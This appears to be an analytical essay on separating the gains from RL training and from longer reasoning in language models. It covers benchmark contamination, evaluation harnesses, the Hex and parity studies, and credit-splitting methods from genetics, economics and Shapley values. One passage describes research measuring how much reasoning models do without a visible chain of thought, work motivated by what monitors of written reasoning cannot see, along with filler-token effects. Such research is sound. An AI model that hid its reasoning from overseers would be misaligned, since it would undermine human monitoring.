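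Training a base model on reasoning text from RL-trained models can bias the comparison the other way. DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from an early R1's outputs, so comparing a later model with V3 understates what RL contributed. Comparing R1 with R1-0528 is safer because both started from the same base.

A model can learn a lot from such text. DeepSeek trained Qwen3 8B Base, a small open model, on R1-0528's chains of thought. The trained model scored 86.0% on AIME 2024, 10 points more than Qwen's own reasoning model of that size, although it scored 0.9 points lower on GPQA Diamond. If a developer mixed text like this into the last part of pre-training, the "base" model would be able to write long, useful chains of thought before any RL.

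### New data, leaked questions and tools

A tenfold increase in RL compute often comes with different training problems. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, Grok 3's RL was mainly on mathematics and coding. For Grok 4, xAI says it expanded its checkable problems to "many more domains". Humanity's Last Exam covers many subjects, so some of the gain there could come from practice in those subjects rather than from more compute. Attributing the whole gain to compute would overstate how well RL scales.

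Leaked test questions also inflate a newer model's gain. TBPN Digest takes Grok 4's perfect score on AIME 2025 as a sign of contamination but reports no test of this. For R1-0528, we can at least compare dates. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before that year's AIME and the February round of HMMT, a competition run by Harvard and MIT students. So R1 can't have trained on those questions, but R1-0528 could have. Both models could have trained on the 2024 questions.

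The odds in the last column below are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so an accuracy of 70% gives odds of 7 to 3. Odds account for a percentage point being harder to gain near 100%.

| Test | R1 | R1-0528 | Gain | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNMO 2024 (a Chinese olympiad) | 78.8% | 86.9% | 8.1 points | 1.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 91.4% | 11.6 points | 2.7 |
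| AIME 2025 | 70.0% | 87.5% | 17.5 points | 3.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | 41.7% | 79.4% | 37.7 points | 5.4 |

The gains on the 2025 tests are much larger in points, as they would be if questions had leaked, but the gains on the two AIME years are close in odds, so the ceiling on scores explains most of the difference between them. HMMT still stands out, which could be due to leaked questions or to the test's difficulty, since hard problems often benefit most from longer reasoning. A leak would probably have inflated the matched-length gain more than the added-length gain, because a model that remembers an answer doesn't need a long chain to find it.

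Tools make both RL and token counts harder to interpret. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 to use certain tools, unlike Grok 3. When a model searches the web or runs a program, it gets information that it neither learned in training nor worked out in its chain of thought. If a comparison matches only the tokens each model writes, the model with tools will seem to get more from each token.

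Tools and parallel reasoning could have a large effect on Grok 4's scores. According to *Grok 4 Various Things*, Artificial Analysis measured Grok 4 at 24% on Humanity's Last Exam, against the 44% that xAI claimed. xAI labels its results on the full exam as using Python and internet tools, so tools may explain much of the 20-point gap. Grok 4 Heavy, which considers several hypotheses in parallel and so spends more tokens per question, may explain some of the rest.

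We can't simply subtract the tools' contribution, though, because RL also taught the model when to search and what to search for. RL and tools therefore interact much as RL and reasoning length do.

### One model in two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 scores were 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. RL can't explain the gap, because both scores come from the same trained model.

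Longer thinking can't explain the difference either. ARC Prize found that Astra used 49% fewer tokens in total with the Provider Adapter, counting only the combinations of game and effort setting that it solved in both harnesses. A plot of accuracy against tokens would therefore make Astra look like a better model in the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness.

Comparisons can mislead when a newer model gets a better harness than an older one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. That comparison shows a gain of 92 points, but the gain is 55 points when both models use the Standard harness. The other 37 points, or 40% of the apparent progress, come from the harness.

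Using the Standard harness for every model is fairer across companies, but it puts a model at a disadvantage if its developer trained it to build on its earlier reasoning, which this harness discards. ARC Prize now reports both scores with labels. To separate the gains from RL and longer reasoning, both the older and newer models should run in both harnesses, because the newer model may also make better use of the harness that keeps earlier reasoning.

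### Gains with no visible reasoning

The simplest way to rule out longer reasoning is to make models answer immediately, without a chain of thought. Greenblatt did this with mathematics problems in Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*. He wanted to know how much reasoning a model can do that someone monitoring its written reasoning wouldn't see. He expressed the results as time horizons, using Claude Opus 4.5's estimates of how long each problem takes a person, and he lists the use of these estimates as an important caveat. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* extends the method to 43 benchmarks.

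These measurements give the accuracy surface at zero length. If a new model does better there, the improvement can't come from longer chains, but it could come from a larger base model or better pre-training data rather than RL. Ord's method would include such an improvement in the matched-length gain and so attribute it to RL.

Models can differ widely in how well they answer without a chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop* tests models on questions that require combining facts, such as "In what year was the author of *Emma* born?" With no chain of thought, Claude Opus 4 answered 17% of two-hop questions and 5% of three-hop questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% and 18%. The two models come from different companies, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of any one kind of training.

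Gemini 3 Pro's score is also less certain, because users can't turn its reasoning off. The researchers wrote the start of its answer and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. They note that this unusual set-up might have lowered the score, with a small chance that it raised it.

An improvement at zero reasoning length could also come from RL. In Xue and colleagues' experiments, RL under a cap of 128 tokens taught a small model to give the answer with almost no working. Commercial developers may include some short tasks in their RL.

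Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* also makes it harder to say what counts as longer reasoning. Opus 4.5's score on fairly easy competition problems rose from 45% to 51% when the researchers gave it meaningless text, such as a row of numbers, before it had to answer. Repeating the question many times had a similar effect. Counting from 1 to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on two-hop questions from 46% to 60%. Earlier studies had found no such benefit in models released before 2024.

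The extra tokens contain no reasoning, but they give the model more computation before it answers. Some of the gain from longer chains in recent models may therefore come from this computation rather than from the text in them. It is unclear whether newer models learned to use it through RL or some other change.

### What only developers can measure

A developer can save *checkpoints*, or copies of the model, after known amounts of RL compute. It could then test each checkpoint at the same average token counts, in the same harness, with and without tools, on questions written after training ended. This would fill in a large part of the accuracy surface, including the base model's scores. Outsiders can run some of these tests on V3-Base, R1 and R1-0528, but they don't have the checkpoints in between and don't know how much RL each model received.

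Separating compute from data would cost much more than testing saved checkpoints, which requires no new training. To learn what ten times the RL would have done without new problems, xAI would have to repeat Grok 4's RL on Grok 3's data. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. If half of that went on RL, a full repeat would cost about $245 million. A developer would probably run smaller versions instead and assume that the results hold at full scale.

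Among developers of the commercial models discussed here, OpenAI has come closest to publishing a test that separates the gains from RL and from longer reasoning, but its chart for o1 leaves out the thinking lengths. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pre-training, RL and alignment together. ARC Prize's results show how effort and harness affect the finished Astra model, but they don't include any earlier checkpoint. Nohara and colleagues' 2026 comparison of RL runs lacks the pre-RL scores needed for such a test.

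## Hex and parity: small problems where both quantities can be varied

Outsiders can't get the checkpoints they would need to measure a commercial model's accuracy at each combination of training and thinking, but researchers can train small systems from scratch and vary both. Two such studies found very different relations between training and thinking. In the board game Hex, more training makes up for less thinking, and vice versa, at a steady rate. In a puzzle about odd and even numbers, RL helps by making the model's answers longer.

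### Trading training for search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studied Hex more than three years before OpenAI released o1. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained agents with AlphaZero, a method in which an agent improves by playing against itself. For each position, a neural network assigns a probability to each move and estimates who will win. A *tree search* then uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, adding one position, or *node*, at a time. Searching more nodes takes more computation per move, so it corresponds to a longer chain of thought in a language model.

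Jones trained about 200 agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved about 2,800 snapshots during training. On the 9×9 board, he varied the search during play from 1 node to 512. He measured strength in Elo, a rating scale on which a player with a lead of D points wins a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of games, or about 76% for a 200-point lead.

For a fixed playing strength, each tenfold increase in training compute let an agent do with about 15 times less search compute, until the search was down to a single node. If the network stays the same size, search compute is proportional to the number of nodes. Starting from an agent that needs 512 nodes, the rate gives these equally strong combinations:

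| Training compute | Nodes needed for the same strength |
|---|---|
| 1× | 512 |
| 10× | 34 |
| 100× | 2.3 |
| about 200× | 1 |

Jones's explanation is that search only has to work out the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet.

### What the full grid settles

For R1-Zero and Claude 3.5, we didn't have the score of a lightly trained model that thinks for a long time. Jones could measure the equivalent in Hex by giving an early snapshot a 512-node search. Because every combination of training and search is available, the exchange rate between them comes from agents that actually played, without extrapolation.

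The grid also comes close to allowing a clean split of a gain. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), a later study of the same method, notes that Jones's agents gained Elo in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope on every board size. Together with a constant exchange rate, this gives

Elo = a × (log C_train + 0.85 × log C_search) + c

where C_train and C_search are the two amounts of compute, and a and c are constants. The figure 0.85 is 1 / log 15, with logarithms to base 10. Each input adds the same number of Elo points whatever the level of the other, so the order in which we count them makes no difference. The formula can't hold near perfect play, where neither input has anything left to add.

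Even here, the clean split depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose, for illustration, that ten times the training is worth 200 Elo. Fifteen times the search is then also worth 200. Against an opponent as strong as the starting agent, either change alone raises the win rate from 50% to 76%, and both together raise it to 91%. Whichever change we count first accounts for 26 percentage points and the other for 15, although both add the same Elo.

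AlphaZero training also uses search. During self-play, the agent searches before each move, and the network learns to predict the moves the search favours and the winner of the game. Jones kept this training search at 64 nodes, so, as *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) points out, differences along the search axis come entirely from search after training. But the training axis measures training with a 64-node search, and a different number of nodes would probably have produced a different grid. The length caps in Xue and colleagues' RL experiments had the same kind of effect.

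### The control that language models lack

A tree search is a separate program from the network, and the researcher decides how many nodes it explores. It runs with any network, even an untrained one, because the rules of Hex determine who has won when the search reaches the end of a game. But a model writes its own chain of thought, so what the extra tokens contain depends on what the model has learned. When Tarunokusumo and Cunha forced a small model to keep thinking, its accuracy fell.

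The closest thing to a node count for a language model is the number of separate attempts, which researchers can set for any model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) estimated pass@k at different numbers of attempts for 106 checkpoints, which had between 5 million and 901 million parameters and were trained on up to about 120 billion tokens. It then compared models with the same training compute and the same compute for answering. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model scored 49.9%, while the best model with a conventional ratio of training text to parameters, which had 455 million parameters, scored 27.3%. The budgets imply that the small model had trained on about twelve times as much text and got about 27 attempts per question, while the large one got about two.

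The grid therefore shows a trade-off between training decisions and attempts, but the training is pre-training, and the extra compute goes to more attempts rather than longer chains. Roberts and colleagues leave an explicit model of post-training to future work.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* varies only the amount of RL. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) holds RL compute roughly fixed and studies how best to divide it. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) is closer to Jones's work on board sizes because it varies model size and problem size, but it does not vary the amount of RL. It tests five models, which DeepSeek distilled from R1, on four tasks, including parity, the odd-or-even puzzle discussed below. When the task was to add a list of numbers, accuracy fell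 roughly exponentially as the list grew, and larger models could handle longer lists.

People have nevertheless applied the Hex result to language models. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites Jones for the view that ten times the inference compute is often worth between 0.5 and 1 order of magnitude of pre-training compute. The Hex figure, 0.85 of an order of magnitude, falls within that range. But Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* found that the size of the tradeoff varies by technique and domain. Similarly, in the simplified mathematical model in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), drawing more candidate answers beats adding training data when the task is easy enough and the model choosing among the answers is good, and the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. The steady rate in Hex was measured for AlphaZero agents on small boards,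 and there is little reason to expect the same number elsewhere.

### Parity, with and without working

The second study varies how often a model sees worked solutions. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to tell whether a row of ones and zeros has an odd or even number of ones. This property is called the row's *parity*.

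The training text mixes short demonstrations, which give the row and then the answer, with long ones, which also give the parity after each digit. For the row 1, 0, 1, 1, the long version lists odd, odd, even, odd. A share p of the demonstrations are long. The main experiments use rows of 50 digits, so a short answer takes 1 token, compared with 50 for a long one.

The model learns almost nothing from short demonstrations. Changing any one digit flips the answer, so a model that has used 49 of the 50 digits can still only guess. Researchers believe that the number of examples needed to learn to give the parity in one step grows exponentially with the length of the row. In a long demonstration, each step only combines the previous result with one more digit, and a model learns to do this quickly.

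After training on text prediction alone, the model reproduces the mixture. It writes a long answer with probability p and is nearly always right, or writes a short answer and guesses. Its accuracy is therefore

p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

which is 62.5% when a quarter of the demonstrations are long. That is the accuracy if we draw each token at random according to its probability. Under *greedy decoding*, where the model always takes its most probable token, it does worse.

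The outcome depends on whether the model stops or continues after the first token. A long answer begins with the parity of the first digit, and a short guess matches that token half the time. If a share p of the demonstrations are long, then among answers that begin this way, 2p/(1 + p) continue and (1 − p)/(1 + p) stop. When p is below 1/3, stopping is more probable, so the greedy model stops after one token and is right half the time. In the experiments, models failed when p was below about one third and succeeded above it. With a quarter of the demonstrations long, the greedy model was still at chance after nearly 13 million sequences.

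### How RL makes the answers longer

RL rewards right answers, and long answers are right about twice as often as short ones. Consider the simplest method in the paper, which keeps the model's correct attempts and trains on them. If a share p of attempts are long before a round, the share afterwards is

p′ = 2p / (1 + p)

This doubles the odds, p / (1 − p), of a long answer in every round. Here is the calculation when only 5% of the demonstrations are long:

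| Rounds of RL | Long answers | Accuracy when sampling | Accuracy under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 52% | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 55% | 50% |
| 2 | 17% | 59% | 50% |
| 3 | 30% | 65% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 73% | 100% |

The greedy score jumps when the share of long answers passes one third. The reward has no term for length, and RL only increases how often the model uses a method for computing parity that it already had.

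When a quarter of the demonstrations were long, RL raised the transformers' accuracy from chance to 100% within a few iterations, and their answers grew from 1 token to 50. Three RL algorithms, including GRPO, gave similar results. The calculation is too optimistic when long demonstrations are rarer. When 5% were long, Tsilivis and colleagues found that RL was unreliable if it started after 20,000 steps of text prediction, and succeeded more often if it started after 50,000. When RL started too early, the answers could get longer without becoming accurate, because the model hadn't yet learned the steps for solving the problem.

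The paper also proves a version of this result for a simpler model made of linear predictors, with a reward that checks every step. Text prediction followed by RL learns parity in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the row's length, provided that long demonstrations are not exponentially rare. The guarantee covers a share of long demonstrations that shrinks as one over the square of the length, which is 1 in 2,500 for 50 digits, but not one that halves with every added digit, which would be about 1 in 10^15. The number of RL rounds grows only with the logarithm of how rare long demonstrations are, as expected from the doubling odds.

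### Substitution and mediation

In Hex, training and search are *substitutes*, since an agent with more of one needs less of the other. In parity, length is a *mediator*, the route by which RL affects accuracy. Here is the four-cell table for the greedy model with a quarter of the demonstrations long:

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 50% | about 100% |
| After RL | about 50% | 100% |

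The after-RL score for short answers is inferred, because RL gives the model no new way to find the parity in one step. RL adds almost nothing at either length, so the matched-length gain is close to zero and the added-length gain is about 50 points. Counting length first gives the same split, because there is no interaction. Ord's method would therefore assign all of the gain to length. But the model wrote short answers until RL changed its habits, so RL also caused the whole gain. Attributing 100% of the gain to length and 0% to RL is arithmetically correct, but it would be a poor guide for anyone deciding whether to run the RL.

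In the terms used for OpenAI's o1 chart, RL has a large total slope and a partial slope of zero. R1-Zero's growing responses partly fit this pattern, while o3's threefold reduction in tokens relative to o1 looks more like Hex.

The parity case is special because the gain doesn't require RL. A rule that stops the model from ending its answer at the second token would also produce the long method, because the model can already carry out the steps. There is no comparable rule for Claude 3.5.

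### Where the parity account holds

Tsilivis and colleagues tested the same recipe on less artificial tasks. When models were trained from scratch to multiply two five-digit numbers, mostly on short demonstrations, their accuracy could rise from about 0% to 100% when RL began. They also fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K's school word problems, keeping the worked solution in only 5% of the examples. Accuracy levelled off below that of a model that had seen every solution. RL then closed the gap quickly while the answers grew longer.

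The Llama runs kept improving after that point, and their answers no longer resembled the demonstrations. The researchers suspect that RL first brings out the rare solutions from fine-tuning and later draws on what the model learned in pre-training. The parity mechanism covers only the first of these stages.

Two variations suggest when RL improves accuracy by lengthening answers. With worked solutions in 1% of the examples, RL lengthened the answers from almost every starting checkpoint, and accuracy rose as they lengthened. In the two runs where answers didn't lengthen, accuracy levelled off at a low value. With no worked solutions, RL succeeded from only two checkpoints, and the answers did not get longer in either case. The paper again points to what the model had learned in pre-training as the explanation.

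In a further parity experiment, Tsilivis and colleagues added demonstrations of medium length, which skip every second step of the calculation. They then applied RL with a length penalty to two checkpoints of the same model. After 50,000 training steps of text prediction, the model had learned the medium method, and RL made it accurate and brief. After 5,000, it had learned only the long method, and RL with the same penalty failed. Without the penalty, RL succeeded from both checkpoints. Whether RL has to work through longer answers can therefore depend on how much the model learned before RL began.

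## How other fields divide credit between interacting causes

In the parity puzzle, Ord's method would credit the whole gain to length, although the answers grew longer only because of RL. For decades, geneticists have similarly argued about how much of a trait comes from genes and how much from the environment, and economists about how much of a country's growth comes from better technology and how much from more machinery. In both fields, people have reached different splits from the same data because they were answering different questions.

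### Bricks, mortar and genes

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin argues that when causes interact to produce a single result, nobody can say how much of it each cause produced. In his example, two men build a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But when one man only makes mortar and his partner does all the bricklaying, Lewontin considers it absurd to divide the credit according to how much mortar and how much brick the wall contains. Nor can we say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes. In the same way, if a model solves a problem because it has learned to check its work and has enough tokens to do so, we can't say what fraction of the solution came from each.

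Geneticists usually ask about differences between people instead. They measure how much a trait varies in a population and divide the variance into parts:

V(trait) = V(genes) + V(environment) + V(interaction) + 2 × covariance

The interaction term covers cases where the same environment affects different genotypes differently, and the covariance term covers cases where certain genes and environments tend to occur together. *Heritability* is V(genes) divided by V(trait). A simple way to estimate it is to compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*, the correlation in height is 0.95 for identical twins and 0.55 for fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.8.

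Lewontin's objection is that these shares describe one population at one time. He would rather measure the *norm of reaction*, a graph of the trait against the environment for each genotype. An accuracy-token curve is the same kind of graph, with a model in place of the genotype and tokens in place of the environment. Here are four invented scores:

| | Short chains | Long chains |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 25% |
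| RL-trained model | 25% | 65% |

Suppose that a website collects test results, half from base models and half from RL-trained models. The division of the variance then depends on how many of the tests used long chains:

| Share of the variance due to | 90% of tests with short chains | 90% of tests with long chains |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 20% | 82% |
| Length | 50% | 11% |
| Interaction | 30% | 7% |

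Training's share quadruples although none of the four scores has changed. The second column could also mislead a developer, because length explains only 11% of the variance there, yet lengthening the RL-trained model's chains raises its score by 40 points. Lewontin makes the same point about medicine, where a trait with a heritability of 1 can still respond completely to a change in the environment, as some inherited metabolic disorders do.

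The interaction also looks small in the second column because most of the tests come from one end of the range. Lewontin warns against treating a small interaction in a narrow range of environments as evidence of little interaction elsewhere. He cites measurements of how well fruit-fly larvae with different chromosomes survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. Many of the survival curves cross, so the best chromosome at one temperature isn't the best at another.

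His one exception is *additivity*, where the difference between any two genotypes is the same in every environment. The lines on the graph are then parallel, and the mix of genotypes and environments in the population no longer matters. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988), by the philosopher Elliott Sober, gives an example from physics. As with the wall and the two bricklayers, we can ask whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, because separate laws give the two forces. If the forces point the same way and gravity pulls three times as hard, three quarters of the acceleration is due to gravity.

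### A defence of heritability

Egeland (2023), in *Heritability and Etiology*, accepts that a single person's trait can't be divided between genes and environment. It makes no sense, for example, to say that genes are responsible for 50 kg of someone's 70 kg weight and the environment for the other 20. But he argues that heritability provides evidence about causes. If it is above zero, genetic differences go together with differences in the trait, and changing only the genetic differences should change the trait. Causal relationships typically have these properties, so finding them makes it more likely that genes are a cause.

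Egeland also argues that a result can be local and still causal, since we know that sugar consumption causes diabetes without having tested it in every possible environment. He holds that researchers have found and replicated only a few interactions between human genes and environments, and that these are usually too small to hide the main effects. Many philosophers of biology disagree with him about how useful heritability is. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, suggests that the two sides have different concepts of genetic causation and different purposes.

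Dividing the credit can be defended in a similar way for reasoning models where the interaction is small. If o3's curve is o1's curve shifted sideways, splitting the gain between reinforcement learning and length works well over that range of lengths, even if it fails elsewhere. The defence is weaker for the first step from a base model to a reasoning model. In Ren and colleagues' distillation experiment, similar increases in length came with a gain of 51 points for the largest base model and none for the smallest, so the average effect of length is a poor description of either model.

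### When one cause brings about another

The covariance term raises a different problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates with a basketball example from Dickens and Flynn. Tall, athletic children are more likely to get coaching. Identical twins who share these traits are therefore both more likely to get it, even if they are raised apart. Some of their similarity in skill comes from coaching, but a twin study would count it as genetic.

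An older thought experiment, which Egeland takes from Jencks, makes it look wrong to credit genes with effects that work through the environment. Suppose a society denies schooling to children with red hair. Genes for red hair would then predict low test scores, although most people would blame the discrimination. According to Egeland, however, Lynch and Bourrat argue in *Interpreting Heritability Causally* that estimates should count an environment as genetic if people seek it out, or others give it to them, because of their genes. Sesardic's *Heritability and indirect causation* also defends heritability for cases in which genes act through the environment.

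RL that lengthens the chain of thought poses the same question. Economists have worked out both answers in detail.

### Technology and the machines it brings

Growth accounting, which Robert Solow introduced in 1957, starts from a formula for a country's output Y:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here K is capital (machines, buildings and so on), L is labour, and A is the level of technology, which covers everything that makes the same capital and labour produce more. The exponent α is usually about one third. Writing y for output per worker and k for capital per worker, the growth rates follow

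growth of y = growth of A + α × growth of k

Suppose output per worker and capital per worker both grow by 3% a year. With α at one third, capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth in output. The remaining 2 points must come from technology.

In 1997 the economists Peter Klenow and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare objected that capital doesn't grow independently. Better technology makes each machine more productive, so firms buy more machines. They therefore measured capital relative to output, as K/Y. In the simple case above, without the human capital they also included, rearranging the formula gives

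y = A^(1/(1−α)) × (K/Y)^(α/(1−α))

In the example, capital per worker and output per worker grow at the same rate, so K/Y stays constant and capital contributes nothing. Technology's 2% growth is now multiplied by 1.5, which accounts for all 3 percentage points of growth in output per worker. Capital gets credit only when it grows faster than output, for instance when a government cuts taxes on investment.

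We can do the same with RL and length. On Ord's readings of the o1 chart, a tenfold increase in RL raised accuracy by 16.5 points. If the chains doubled over that increase, length accounts for 9 of those points and RL at a fixed length for 7.5. Suppose that the developer then raises the effort setting so that the chains double again, which adds another 9 points:

| | RL's credit | Length's credit | Total |
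|---|---|---|---|
| Length held fixed, as in Solow | 7.5 points | 18 points | 25.5 points |
| Length allowed to respond, as in Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare | 16.5 points | 9 points | 25.5 points |

Both rows are arithmetically correct. The first helps estimate running costs, because users pay for the tokens behind the 18 points with every answer. The second helps estimate what would be lost without RL, since the chains would not have doubled the first time. The only mistake is to combine RL's credit from the second row with length's credit from the first, which gives 34.5 points because it counts the 9 points from the first doubling twice.

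Much of the disagreement over Claude 3.7 follows the same lines. Ord held length fixed, while Ho and Berg let length vary in standard mode but not in extended thinking, which users can turn on or off.

It's hard to tell how much of a chain's length is a response to RL and how much is a separate choice. R1-Zero had no effort setting, so its longer chains were entirely a response to training. Where users can choose an effort setting, their choice still depends on training, because few would pay for 30 times the tokens from a model that couldn't use them. Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare could compare capital with output because countries already record both. For language models, we would need to estimate how long the chains would have been without RL, at the same price and with the same users.

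### Averaging over the orders

Holding length fixed or letting it respond is a choice about what to credit. Even after making it, we have to decide which cause to add first. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group whose members may achieve more together than separately. For every order in which the members could join, we record how much each one adds on joining, and then we average over the orders. It's the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

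- The shares add up to the total.
- Members who always add the same amount get the same share.
- A member who never adds anything gets nothing.
- If the group plays two games, each member's share of the combined winnings is the sum of its shares in the two games.

With two causes there are only two orders, so RL's share is

½ × (gain from RL with short chains) + ½ × (gain from RL with long chains)

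On Ord's figures for MATH level 5, RL adds 6 points at Claude 3.5's length. With long chains it adds 34 − x, where x is the unmeasured number of points that Claude 3.5 would gain from thirty times the tokens. RL's share is therefore (6 + 34 − x) / 2, or 20 − x/2:

| x | RL's share | Length's share | RL's percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20 points | 14 points | 59% |
| 10 points | 15 points | 19 points | 44% |
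| 28 points | 6 points | 28 points | 18% |

Shapley's rule gives each cause half of the interaction, so we don't have to justify an order. It also reduces the uncertainty: for x between 0 and 28, RL's credit ranges from 6 to 34 points if we can choose any order, but from 6 to 20 under Shapley's rule. That range is still too wide to say which cause mattered more, and only measuring x would narrow it.

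Shapley's rule also depends on how we list the causes. Suppose that x is 0 and that RL training needed both a new algorithm and a new set of problems, neither of which was any use alone. If we list the algorithm, the problems and length as three causes, length adds 28 points when it comes last and nothing otherwise. It comes last in a third of the orders, so its share is 28 / 3, or about 9 points, and the two RL ingredients together get the other 25. If we count RL as one cause instead, length's share is 14 points.

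The rule divides a gain that has already happened, so it's a poor guide to what a developer should do next. If x is 0, RL gets 20 of the 34 points, but the developer now has a model that scores 91% and can gain at most 9 more points on this test. The value of more RL or more tokens depends on how much each would raise the score from there, which can't be worked out from the four corner scores.

### Interactions that depend on the unit

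Measuring a different quantity can make an interaction appear or disappear. In the physics example, gravity pulls three times as hard as electricity, and the accelerations add. If we instead measure the particle's kinetic energy one second after it starts from rest, the result is proportional to the square of its acceleration. Gravity alone gives 9 units, electricity alone gives 1, and both together give 16. The extra 6 units are an interaction, although the physics hasn't changed.

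Test scores behave in a similar way. Suppose that a base model solves 2% of the problems on a hard test, that RL multiplies its odds of a right answer by 4, and that longer chains multiply them by 10:

| | Odds | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, short chains | 0.020 | 2.0% | |
| RL only | 0.082 | 7.5% | 5.5 points |
| Longer chains only | 0.204 | 16.9% | 14.9 points |
| Both | 0.816 | 44.9% | 42.9 points |

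The separate gains add up to about 20 points, less than half of the joint gain, so the interaction is more than 22 points. RL's share of the joint gain is 13% if we count RL first and 65% if we count it second.

In log-odds, RL adds ln 4, or 1.39, and longer reasoning adds ln 10, or 2.30. Together they add ln 40, or 3.69, which is exactly the sum, so there is no interaction and RL's share is 38% whichever is added first. Similarly, in the Hex results, the Elo gains from training and search don't depend on which is added first, but the percentage-point gains in win rate do.

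Log-odds are a reasonable unit if each change improves a model's ability by a fixed amount and the test has a few very easy problems, a few very hard ones and many in between. On such a test, a small improvement lets a model that scores 2% solve few additional problems, because few are just beyond its ability. The same improvement lets a model that scores 30% solve many more. Part of the interaction in percentage points then comes from the test's mix of problems. But a user who wants to know how many more problems the model will solve needs percentage points.

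The choice of unit matters less for Claude 3.7 on MATH level 5. For there to be no interaction, Claude 3.5 would have to score 85% with thirty times the tokens if gains are measured in percentage points, or about 89% if they are measured in log-odds. If RL taught the newer model to use long chains, Claude 3.5 would probably score well below both at that length.

With only four scores, we can nearly always find a unit that removes the interaction. If RL and longer reasoning each raise the score, whether or not the other is present, we can stretch some parts of the scale and compress others until the gains add up. Finding no interaction in a unit chosen after seeing the data is therefore weak evidence that the gains are separable. We need a reason for the unit that doesn't depend on those four scores, such as a curve that also fits many other models.

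Two patterns remain after any change of unit that keeps scores in the same order. In one, a cause has no effect on its own. If Claude 3.5 gained exactly nothing from longer chains while Claude 3.7 gained 28 points, the gain would be zero for Claude 3.5 and nonzero for Claude 3.7 in every such unit. Taken literally, Ord's remark that RL "unlocked" the use of long chains describes this case.

The other is a reversal, where RL helps at one length and hurts at another. If RL and length don't interact in some unit, the score in that unit is one number for the amount of RL plus another for the length, so RL has the same effect at every length. Converting back to percentage points can change the size of that effect, but can't make it a gain at one length and a loss at another.

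Lewontin's crossing lines show a reversal, and Tarunokusumo and Cunha's small model may show one too. With RL, it scored 11 points higher under a tight token cap but 2 points lower without one. The 2-point gap, measured on 1,319 problems, could be chance. Where a reversal is real, no single figure describes RL's effect, so we have to state the reasoning length at which we measured it.

### Growth accounting for AI

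AI researchers use a version of growth accounting that divides progress between compute and *algorithmic efficiency*, which is how much less compute a newer method needs for the same performance. In 2025 and 2026 they disagreed over whether RL belongs in this calculation.

Ho and Berg's compute-equivalent gain counts RL as if it were an efficiency gain. They estimated that a reasoning model scores like an older model with perhaps ten times the pre-training compute. By contrast, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), a blog post whose author claims no expertise in the subject, puts RL with checkable rewards among the changes "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. The post lists long reasoning and the training that makes it possible as a single item, so it doesn't divide credit between them.

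Both positions are partly right. Expressing RL's gain as a multiple of pre-training compute makes sense for scores that a larger base model could reach. If a small RL-trained model and a much larger base model both score 60%, the RL has saved a measurable amount of pre-training. But if no base model has come close to a score, the multiple depends entirely on how we extrapolate the older models' curve. The missing base-at-length score presents the same problem, except that we would have to extrapolate over tokens instead of pre-training compute.

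Interactions also complicate older estimates of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. According to the post, another 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*, attributes much of this progress to changes that matter more as models grow. One such change was the move in 2017 and 2018 from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the Transformer.

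Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Transformer was worth 10 times the compute at the scale of 2018 and 100 times at the scale of 2025, and that compute grew 1,000-fold in between. Counting in LSTM-equivalent compute, the total gain is 100,000-fold, or five factors of ten:

| Order | Algorithm | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm first | 1 factor of ten | 4 factors of ten |
| Compute first | 2 factors of ten | 3 factors of ten |
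| Shapley average | 1.5 factors of ten | 3.5 factors of ten |

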